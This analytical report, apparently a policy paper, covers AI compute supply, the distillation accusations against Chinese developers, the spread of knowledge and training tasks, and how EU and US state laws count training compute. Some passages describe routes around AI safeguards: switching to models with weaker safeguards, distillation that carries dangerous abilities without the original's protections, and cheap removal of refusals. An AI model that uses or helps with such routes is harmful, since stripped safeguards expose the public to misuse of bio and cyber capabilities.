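Anthropic's compute suppliers have several kinds of power over it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and sell models of their own. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first when chips are scarce, and could learn about its business from its orders. In Teece's terms, the suppliers own the complementary asset, which here is compute. Anthropic has responded by leasing data centres for its exclusive use, with rent of about $125 billion over five years, but it still depends on outside partners to build and run them.

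OpenAI's accounts show the same dependence. OpenAI had $13.1 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025, according to figures that reached the press and are summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

Only part of a payment to Microsoft is profit, because Microsoft has to buy chips and power. Epoch AI estimates that investment in data centres and equipment now consumes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Some of that money goes to Nvidia, whose AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then grew by about 70 per cent a year. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, even though supply was growing fast. This is consistent with compute being the scarce layer of the industry.

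SpaceX owns the developer xAI, but it has also agreed to provide a rival developer, Anthropic, with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. In an earlier issue of the same newsletter, Parekh reports that SpaceX's AI business brought the company its first profit since going public, in the third quarter. Anthropic's payments probably contributed to that profit.

Suppliers of tasks and human data receive far less. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annual revenue at nearly $1 billion, and Scale AI's at over $1.4 billion in 2024, before Meta took over most of the company. If private tasks determine which models lead, the companies that build the tasks aren't yet collecting much of the value, perhaps because many small suppliers compete for a handful of buyers.

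Having more compute doesn't guarantee more revenue. Anthropic ended 2025 with substantially less compute than OpenAI, but its annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August. The comparison may overstate Anthropic's lead. Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through the cloud companies' marketplaces, including any part that those companies keep, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, First Read*.

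Developers of open-weight models collect the least for the work their models do. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, cites Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and receive about 4 per cent of the money. Taken literally, closed models earn

(96 / 66.7) / (4 / 33.3) ≈ 12

times as much for the same amount of work. This doesn't mean that they are 12 times better. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own chips pays the chip maker and the electricity supplier, and the model's developer gets nothing. Closed models may also do the more valuable jobs. Krikorian, who is Mozilla's chief technology officer, attributes the difference to the software around the model, which the closed developers design to be expensive to leave. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figures don't flatter them commercially.

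None of this measures capability directly. In the filing's most relevant statement, Anthropic tells investors that its ability to develop and train frontier models depends on access to "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, and Anthropic's list takes up 94 pages, so the statement alone proves little. The $895 billion it has promised to spend is stronger evidence. Much of that will pay for serving customers, but a company that believed private tasks could replace compute would be unlikely to promise so much.

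### Models that speed up their own developers' research

A developer can also gain an advantage by using its best models in its own research before anyone else has access to them. If those models write code, design experiments and build practice tasks, they could help the developer extend a small lead.

Anthropic has told investors that it expects this. In the amendment of 2 November, quoted by Rijo, it warned that it might "imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In a further amendment eight days later, it said it had met the definition, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic would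 lose to its rivals without it. A company about to sell shares has a reason to describe its prospects this way, although it is also legally liable for false statements.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the research the models can speed up. If they make a share s of the work f times faster and leave the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

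If half of a project's time goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments, models that write code ten times faster make the project only 1.8 times faster. No improvement in coding alone can make it more than twice as fast. To do better, the models would have to choose experiments more cleverly or run them with less compute. Since experiments already take most of the research compute, a developer with many chips should get more out of an automated researcher than one with few.

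The commercial record doesn't yet show that a developer's lead reinforces itself. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 per cent in the third quarter, when Mowshowitz thinks its models compared less well with OpenAI's in practical use. But one quarter is weak evidence against a self-reinforcing lead, because any gain from faster research would reach customers only after the next models were trained and released.

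Internal use creates a different problem for a regulator than private tasks do, because the automated researchers run on inference compute, which a count of training FLOP leaves out. Two developers could report training runs of the same size while one used many times more compute than the other to work out how to train its next model.

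## Records of copying: distillation, staff moves and shared suppliers

Private tasks and methods keep a developer ahead only until its rivals obtain them or find something that works as well. Rivals can train on a released model's outputs, work out how the model was made, hire people who already know, or buy practice tasks from the developer's suppliers.

### The accusations of distillation

Most of the evidence on distillation comes from companies that want to stop it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on the outputs of Claude models, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Anthropic used network and account data to attribute the accounts to the three companies, and traced some of DeepSeek's to individual researchers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence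 report September 2026* (2026) names more companies and reports much larger volumes.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February statement | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
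| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

These counts don't translate directly into training data. An exchange is one request and one reply, and an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish a task. At 50 per task, MiniMax's 13 million would cover 260,000 tasks. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Some of the exchanges counted for these two companies therefore served customers, although Moonshot kept at least some of those for training.

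Three US agencies supported the accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both of those models came out in the second half of that year. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not to achieve the scores that made R1 famous.

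The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. A White House official had already made that accusation by 22 July (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Fable 5 had been public for only six weeks by then, so Moonshot probably had time to use its outputs only near the end of K3's training.

The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling chips to China and argues that the fast progress of Chinese developers is not evidence against those restrictions, because much of that progress came from American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues for sanctions on the companies but concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one developer's work. The number of exchanges can't settle that question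 because it doesn't measure how much a model improved.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) did not immediately answer a request for comment on the agencies' advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. The commerce ministry instead argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). DeepSeek had written earlier, in its paper on R1, that it did not deliberately put OpenAI's outputs into V3-Base's pretraining data, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

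### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by copying. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Its best-documented evidence is a set of models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own R1 model.

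| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 14-billion-parameter model is the most striking. It scored the same on GPQA as DeepSeek's ordinary V3 chat model and 30 points higher on AIME. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so this model's pretraining took about

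6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is less than half of V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Smaller models score lower, especially on the harder tests. For the two smallest models, the mathematics scores may even overstate how well the method works, because DeepSeek built those models from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics.

DeepSeek's paper describes training these models with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 written examples. Epoch AI instead describes them as trained on R1's full probabilities for every next token, which an outsider normally can't see. The paper's account makes the result more relevant to a rival who has only text. DeepSeek still had an advantage over such a rival because it could use R1's complete reasoning.

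How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute for the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less for the same MATH score. Its evidence is thinner for a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other techniques also contributed. OpenAI's small "mini" models, which Epoch AI takes to be distilled, come close to the full-sized ones in many comparisons. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

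From this Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can save a follower several-fold in compute but probably not tenfold. Even the smaller saving would matter a great deal. If leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year and a follower has a tenth as much compute, it should trail by about ten months. Suppose distillation saves it a factor of four. The remaining gap is 10/4 = 2.5, and the expected lag becomes

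12 × ln 2.5 / ln 15 ≈ 4 months

which is what Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in early 2026. The match doesn't prove that distillation produced the short lag, since better methods or training aimed at the benchmarks could do the same. It does show that a saving of the size Epoch AI considers plausible would be enough.

Distillation barely shows up in a count of the follower's own compute. Epoch AI puts the data that MiniMax may have collected at 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. For a model the size of Kimi K2, one pass through that much text takes

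6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²² FLOP

or about 0.6 per cent of its pretraining. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to only about 4 billion tokens.

### Why a follower still needs reinforcement learning

DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model its own RL for more than 10,000 steps, and the model then scored 47 per cent on AIME 2024. A model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent. At first sight, these results suggest that a small developer could skip RL altogether. R1 had found ways of reasoning that the smaller model's own attempts seldom produced, and fine-tuning passed them on with little compute.

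Imitation is easier on mathematics problems with a single final answer than on long tasks, where Taboga's point about recovering from errors applies. If the stronger model always opens the right file when it fixes the date-counting bug, its records never show what to do after editing the wrong one, and a copy could learn that only through its own RL. Epoch AI cites Lambert for the same conclusion, that reasoning across many kinds of environment typically takes large-scale RL.

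Imitation also gives a follower little chance of passing the model it copies. To go further it needs tasks and graders.

Anthropic's two accounts suggest that followers get some of these from the closed models too. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against marking schemes. Even if Claude had graded one attempt in each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, it would have covered less than 3 per cent of the attempts in the R1-Zero run, so it could not have been the main grader for RL on that scale. In the later cases, according to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its RL environments, Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi had it rebuild programmers' working environments from records of their sessions.

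These followers used Anthropic's model to make new practice tasks rather than obtaining the company's private ones. The new tasks may serve them just as well, though it is unknown whether they are as good as the leaders' own. The leaders sell access to models that can write and check practice tasks, and such a model partly replaces the private collections that Premise 2 treats as the thing to protect.

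Zhipu attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training. Anthropic says that before the release, Zhipu's researchers built hacking challenges from public data on software vulnerabilities, collected solutions from another American developer's model, and used Claude to grade them. If so, the gains still came from post-training, but they depended on access to two leading developers' models. Zhipu had first tried Fable, but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards made the attempt unproductive and moved to models whose safeguards its staff thought weaker. A developer's precautions therefore protect it only partly if its competitors are less careful.

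Distillation can also transfer abilities that nobody was trying to copy. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. The distilled model gains these abilities without the original's safeguards, which is a bigger problem for a regulator than the lost revenue.

### Attempts to stop distillation

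A developer can't stop distillation completely while it sells a capable model, but it can make copying slower and less rewarding. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. A developer can also restrict its best model to selected customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A leader's protected period therefore lasts until almost immediately after it starts selling the model widely.

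Developers could detect the fraudulent accounts faster by comparing records. Anthropic shares some technical indicators with other laboratories, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about competition law has limited such sharing.

The government has mostly warned and gathered information. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to name the responsible companies and allow sanctions against them. The next day, the White House promised in a memo to share information with developers. It also wrote that copied models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

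In October, members of both parties proposed a separate bill that would have a federal agency write guidance on defences against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). By mid-October, the government had not used distillation as grounds for adding any company to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Zhipu was on the list for other reasons. The House bill was still pending in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*).

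Sanctions could come too late to contain what has already spread. Once a developer publishes the weights of a distilled model, other companies can build on it without using the original model. Just Security cites an analysis that found such second-hand spread among Chinese laboratories.

### How knowledge moves

Sometimes a rival can reproduce an advance after learning only that it is possible. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculates that o1's was ten times as high. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Even if the rumour is true, OpenAI's lead was longer than two weeks, because it had presumably finished o1 well before announcing it.

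In an earlier example from biology, academics built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's breakthrough in the same field. They knew AlphaFold 2's general design but few of the details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90, so the public outline was enough to reproduce most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

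Neither case shows that copying makes compute unimportant. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. MiniMax's and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments also suggests they can't simply copy the leaders' findings.

Leading developers also learn from followers. DeepSeek, for example, published group relative policy optimization, which any laboratory can use. Closed developers publish much less, so followers that publish their methods may give away more knowledge than they gain.

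Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Epoch AI cites moves from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral as an example of this knowledge reaching smaller companies. But higher pay attracts researchers to the leading American companies. A junior researcher earns roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring probably spreads knowledge faster among the rich laboratories than to companies with little compute.

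Trade-secret law gives leading developers some protection, mainly against people who take files when they leave. It doesn't stop researchers from using their general skills at a new job, and because much of the know-how in this field is tacit, it is hard to tell which knowledge is a trade secret and which is general skill.

### Suppliers and public collections

When a supplier sells the same environment to several laboratories, none of them gets a lead from it. Most of the startups in Kourabi and Patel's account sell under exclusive contracts, which prevent them from selling the same files to other laboratories but do less to stop their staff from applying what they learned on one customer's project to the next. A supplier also knows what each customer wants its models to learn, as the laboratories that left Scale AI after Meta's investment recognised. A breach at a supplier could therefore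 expose several developers' plans at once.

Exclusive access can also end. If the second-hand trade Lambert describes is common, a particular environment might give the leading developer an advantage for about as long as that developer finds the environment useful. The House Homeland Security Committee also found that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with closed models. Anthropic says some services that resell access to Claude save their customers' exchanges and sell them to AI developers. It also says the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts it had bought this way. A developer that buys such records needs no fraudulent accounts of its own, so blocking accounts won't necessarily stop it.

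Followers can also avoid the private market and train on public environments. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-3, which it trained from the base model of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. The company's technical report gives scores of about 91 per cent on AIME 2024 and 69 per cent on LiveCodeBench. Zhipu's own post-trained version of the same base model had scored about 85 and 62 per cent.

This comparison is unusually close to the missing test of premise 2, because two developers post-trained the same base model and one of them used public environments. That developer, Prime Intellect, got the better results on both tests. But its fine-tuning data included outputs from DeepSeek's R1, so its lead can't be attributed to the environments alone, and Zhipu was not one of the leading closed developers. Public tasks are also easiest to find in mathematics and short programming problems, so the result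 is little evidence about office work or long projects.

### Which advantages last

| Asset | How rivals get it | How fast | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea behind a new method | Announcements, papers and hiring | Weeks to months | Experiments and a training run of their own |
| Abilities of a released model | Distillation | Copying can start within a day | Some breadth, and practice at recovering from their own errors |
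| A finished set of tasks | Second-hand purchase, or new tasks written with a rented model | Months, faster for coding and mathematics | The next set, when the model outgrows this one |
| Skill at making and checking tasks | Hiring | Slowly | A team that works well together |
| An unreleased model | No access to its outputs | Only after release | The research it sped up in the meantime |
| Large-scale compute | Purchase or rental | Years, if supply allows | Whatever the leader has added since |

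In Teece's terms, appropriability is weak for the first three assets and fairly tight for the last three. This fits Azoulay and colleagues' suggestion that developers' protection is real but temporary. Their paper leaves room for protection that lasts years, but the pattern here suggests months for much of post-training. A leader can still stay ahead if it produces new tasks and methods faster than the old ones leak. Compute helps because finding a new method mostly involves running experiments.

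Premise 3 therefore holds for recent private material and fails for older material. A regulator who tracked the leaders' private tasks instead of their compute would be tracking something that rivals can often replace within months. Counting compute has a different weakness, because a distilled model can acquire abilities that took another developer's much larger training run to produce.

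## Legal texts: what compute thresholds count and which models they catch

Premise 4, that compute rules count mainly pretraining, is wrong as a description of the law. Four laws single out models by training compute: the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. All four also count fine-tuning and other training that follows pretraining. But they don't count some of the computation that helps make a model capable, including the training of any larger model it learned from.

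### What each law counts

Article 51 of the AI Act sets the European threshold, and a recital describes what compute counts toward it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the details. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The state definitions come from *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

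| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in FLOP | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Fine-tuning and RL | "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning"; the guidelines add "any compute directly contributing to parameter updates" | "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" | Same words as California | Same words as California |
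| Synthetic data | Counted, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Distillation | The guidelines leave out "compute used to train parent model(s)" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned since the 2026 amendment | Not mentioned |
| Revenue condition | None | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | As California, but within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
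| Dates | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure statement from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |

The state laws are so alike because the later two copied the first. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring California's framework. Illinois's main addition to that framework is the audit.

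A company below the revenue line that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must still publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Such companies could exist, because 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million on H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed at $2 per chip-hour, and a startup can raise that much before it has many customers.

All three states also require large developers to report, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The requirement covers the period when only a developer's staff can use a model.

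### Changes in 2026

New York's original law mentioned distillation, which it defined as training a smaller model on a larger one, or on the larger one's outputs, to get similar capabilities. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. The governor signed that law in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed the amendment that replaced it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

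The removed clause on distilled models would have covered less than it seems to, because the original law applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models. MiniMax's final training runs cost about $32 million in the year to September 2025, so the law would not have applied to a follower of that size even if all its models were distilled copies. The clause would mainly have covered small models that the largest developers distilled from their own big ones.

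The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the EU's AI Act. Members of the European Parliament adopted it by 423 votes to 57 on 16 June, with later deadlines for high-risk AI systems (European Parliament, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July and widened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). The Commission's proposal had left the compute threshold unchanged. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that this missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

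The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically.

### The European total in detail

Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes computation used to generate synthetic data that the developer keeps private, even if it discards some of that data. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100.

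The guidelines don't discuss RL attempts separately, but the rule on discarded data seems to cover them. If a model with N active parameters generates G tokens and trains on D of them, the total is

C = 2NG + 6ND

If the developer keeps only one token in ten, the total is 26ND, compared with 8ND if it keeps every token and 6ND in the ordinary formula. A large RL programme that discards most of its tokens therefore pushes a model towards the European threshold faster than pretraining on the same number of training tokens would.

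The compute used to generate synthetic data can alone push a model over a threshold. Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors estimate that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4, which they call an extreme case, took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and another quarter of that to generate private synthetic data, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold. The state laws don't make clear whether the compute used for synthetic data would count.

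The guidelines let developers leave out several other uses of compute:

- training the teacher model in distillation
- training reward models, which score attempts in RL
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluating the finished model
- research experiments that help only through what people learn from them

The last exclusion is probably the largest. Denain and Wu estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs, though part of that went to generating synthetic data, which the guidelines may count. A developer that uses ten times as much compute as a rival to find better methods can therefore report the same total. Premise 4 partly holds here, because the European rules count the RL itself but exclude most of the compute used to discover how to do it well.

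Excluding the teacher model's compute makes practical sense. MiniMax could not have known how much compute Anthropic had used to train Claude, so it could not have added that figure to its own. DeepSeek found answers from OpenAI's models in ordinary web pages. If training on a few such pages meant counting all of OpenAI's training compute, almost every recent language model would exceed the threshold.

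The exclusion also leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and never sells it, then distils it into a student whose own training takes 8 × 10²⁴. If the teacher has 200 billion active parameters and writes a trillion tokens for the student, generating those tokens takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP. This brings the student's total to 8.4 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models placed on the European market, and its definition excludes models used only for research before they reach that market. California's law has no such condition, so it would cover the developer from the start of training if the teacher took more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

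Developers do this arithmetic themselves. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. It expects the estimate before the main pretraining run begins, and a notification within two weeks if the model will exceed the threshold. If a model is near the threshold, a developer could honestly estimate its compute as above or below it.

### When one company modifies another's model

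Companies such as Cursor start from another developer's model, so whether a threshold catches them depends on whose computation counts. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, partly so that such companies would not have to calculate their compute. The Commission also counts later training, but exempts companies that make only small changes.

A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the legal provider of the new version if

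M > B / 3

where M is the compute used for the modification and B is the compute used for the original model. The Commission reasons that so much additional training will change the model significantly, in ways the original developer cannot foresee. Its *General FAQ* says that companies will meet this test only in exceptional circumstances. Those that do must document their own changes, and they take on the heavier duties if the model counts as a systemic risk. Because the guidelines include the compute behind any weights a developer builds on, the total to compare with 10²⁵ is B + M.

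Thomson Reuters's budget of $450,000 would buy about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, at $2 per H100-hour and 25 per cent of the chip's peak speed. The threshold for becoming the provider, a third of the compute behind the base model, is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a base like Kimi K2.5, nearly ten times as much. A company could therefore bring such a model close to the frontier in its own field without becoming its provider.

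The result changes if the company doesn't know B and can't estimate it, because the guidelines then use a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ for a base model that already counts as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other. The lower figure is 3.3 × 10²², and the same $450,000 would buy six times that much compute. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore subject the companies that build on its model to a lower threshold.

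The one-third test can also let a model cross the threshold without giving anyone new duties. If a company uses 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a base model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.15 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. But the modification is only 28 per cent of the base model's compute, so the company does not become the provider. The same can happen with any base between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission calls the test indicative, so it could depart from the test in such a case.

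A more serious weakness is that some dangerous modifications cost very little. The House committees put the cost of removing most of the refusals from Zhipu's model at an estimated $4,400, which would buy about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP at the same prices. That is roughly a thousandth of what the test would require for a base like Kimi K2.5. This failure is unrelated to private RL tasks, and lowering the compute threshold would hardly help.

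The state laws deal with modified models differently. In California and New York, a model counts as a frontier model if the original training and the developer's later modifications together exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. Suppose one company trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another modifies it with 6 × 10²⁵. The result is a frontier model, but on this reading neither company is a frontier developer, so the duties apply to no one. Under the European test, the second company would be the provider, since it used 75 per cent as much compute as the original training. Illinois has a shorter definition that is less clear about whose compute must reach the threshold.

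### Which models the thresholds catch

Composer 2.5, which Cursor developed from Kimi K2.5 mostly with its own compute, tests several of these rules at once. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as the original Kimi K2. That gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which matches Epoch AI's estimate. If this was the reported 15 per cent of Composer 2.5's total, the total is about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the share might refer to chip-hours instead. Chips usually run less efficiently in RL than in pretraining, so an hour of Cursor's work would then contain fewer operations than an hour of Moonshot's. With utilisation of 10 per cent for RL and 25 per cent for pretraining, the total is

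5.8 × 10²⁴ × (1 + (0.85 × 0.10) / (0.15 × 0.25)) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

On both calculations, the base model is below the European threshold and the finished model is above it. Cursor added between 1.3 and 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at least twice the compute used for the base, so it also meets the one-third test. In Europe, Cursor would therefore be the provider of a model that the law presumes to pose systemic risk. The model falls well short of the 10²⁶ threshold in the three American states.

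Counting post-training probably changes the answer for Composer 2.5 too. Pretraining alone would put the model above 10²⁵ FLOP only if Cursor used at least 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its additional pretraining, about an eighth of Cursor's compute on the higher estimate and a third on the lower one. If Cursor used less, a rule of the kind premise 4 describes would have missed the model, which the actual European rule catches.

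| Model | Estimated training compute in FLOP | Above the EU line of 10²⁵? | Above the state line of 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Composer 2.5 | 1.9 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Uncertain |
| Cursor's planned successor | 1.9 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

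These are outside estimates, not the totals companies would report to a regulator. The figure for R1 is probably a little high because it includes Epoch AI's early overestimate of the RL compute. The figure for GPT-5 is uncertain enough that the model could be above 10²⁶. The last row is ten times the total for Composer 2.5, the multiple Cursor announced. Since SpaceX now owns Cursor and the state laws count the combined revenue of affiliated companies, that model would probably be subject to the full set of duties.

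The European threshold catches GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, although the two scored within 2 points of each other on Epoch AI's general index. The threshold would still have helped a regulator, because GPT-5 came out first and examining it would have shown what such a model could do up to six months before anyone could download one. But Kimi K2.5, the model it misses, is harder to control because Moonshot cannot withdraw the published weights.

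Judging by these figures, the state threshold looks badly placed. GPT-5 may be below 10²⁶ because OpenAI replaced some of its pretraining with reasoning training. Raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt Composer 2.5 and possibly GPT-5. This supports premise 5, though the cause is reasoning training, which soon spread to every serious developer, and not a private stock of tasks.

### Objections to counting compute

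Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's writers accept that the usual method adds pretraining and post-training together. Their first objection is to giving every FLOP in that sum the same weight. Suppose pretraining takes C, and reasoning training that takes a tenth as much brings a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Each FLOP of reasoning training has then done the work of

(10C − C) / 0.1C = 90

If a FLOP of RL is worth 90 FLOP of pretraining on average, a regulator could in principle multiply RL compute by 90 before adding it to pretraining compute. But if the developer uses ten times as much RL compute and the total gain only doubles, from 10 to 20, the average value of a FLOP of RL falls to 19 FLOP of pretraining. A weight that suits one model would therefore be badly wrong for the next.

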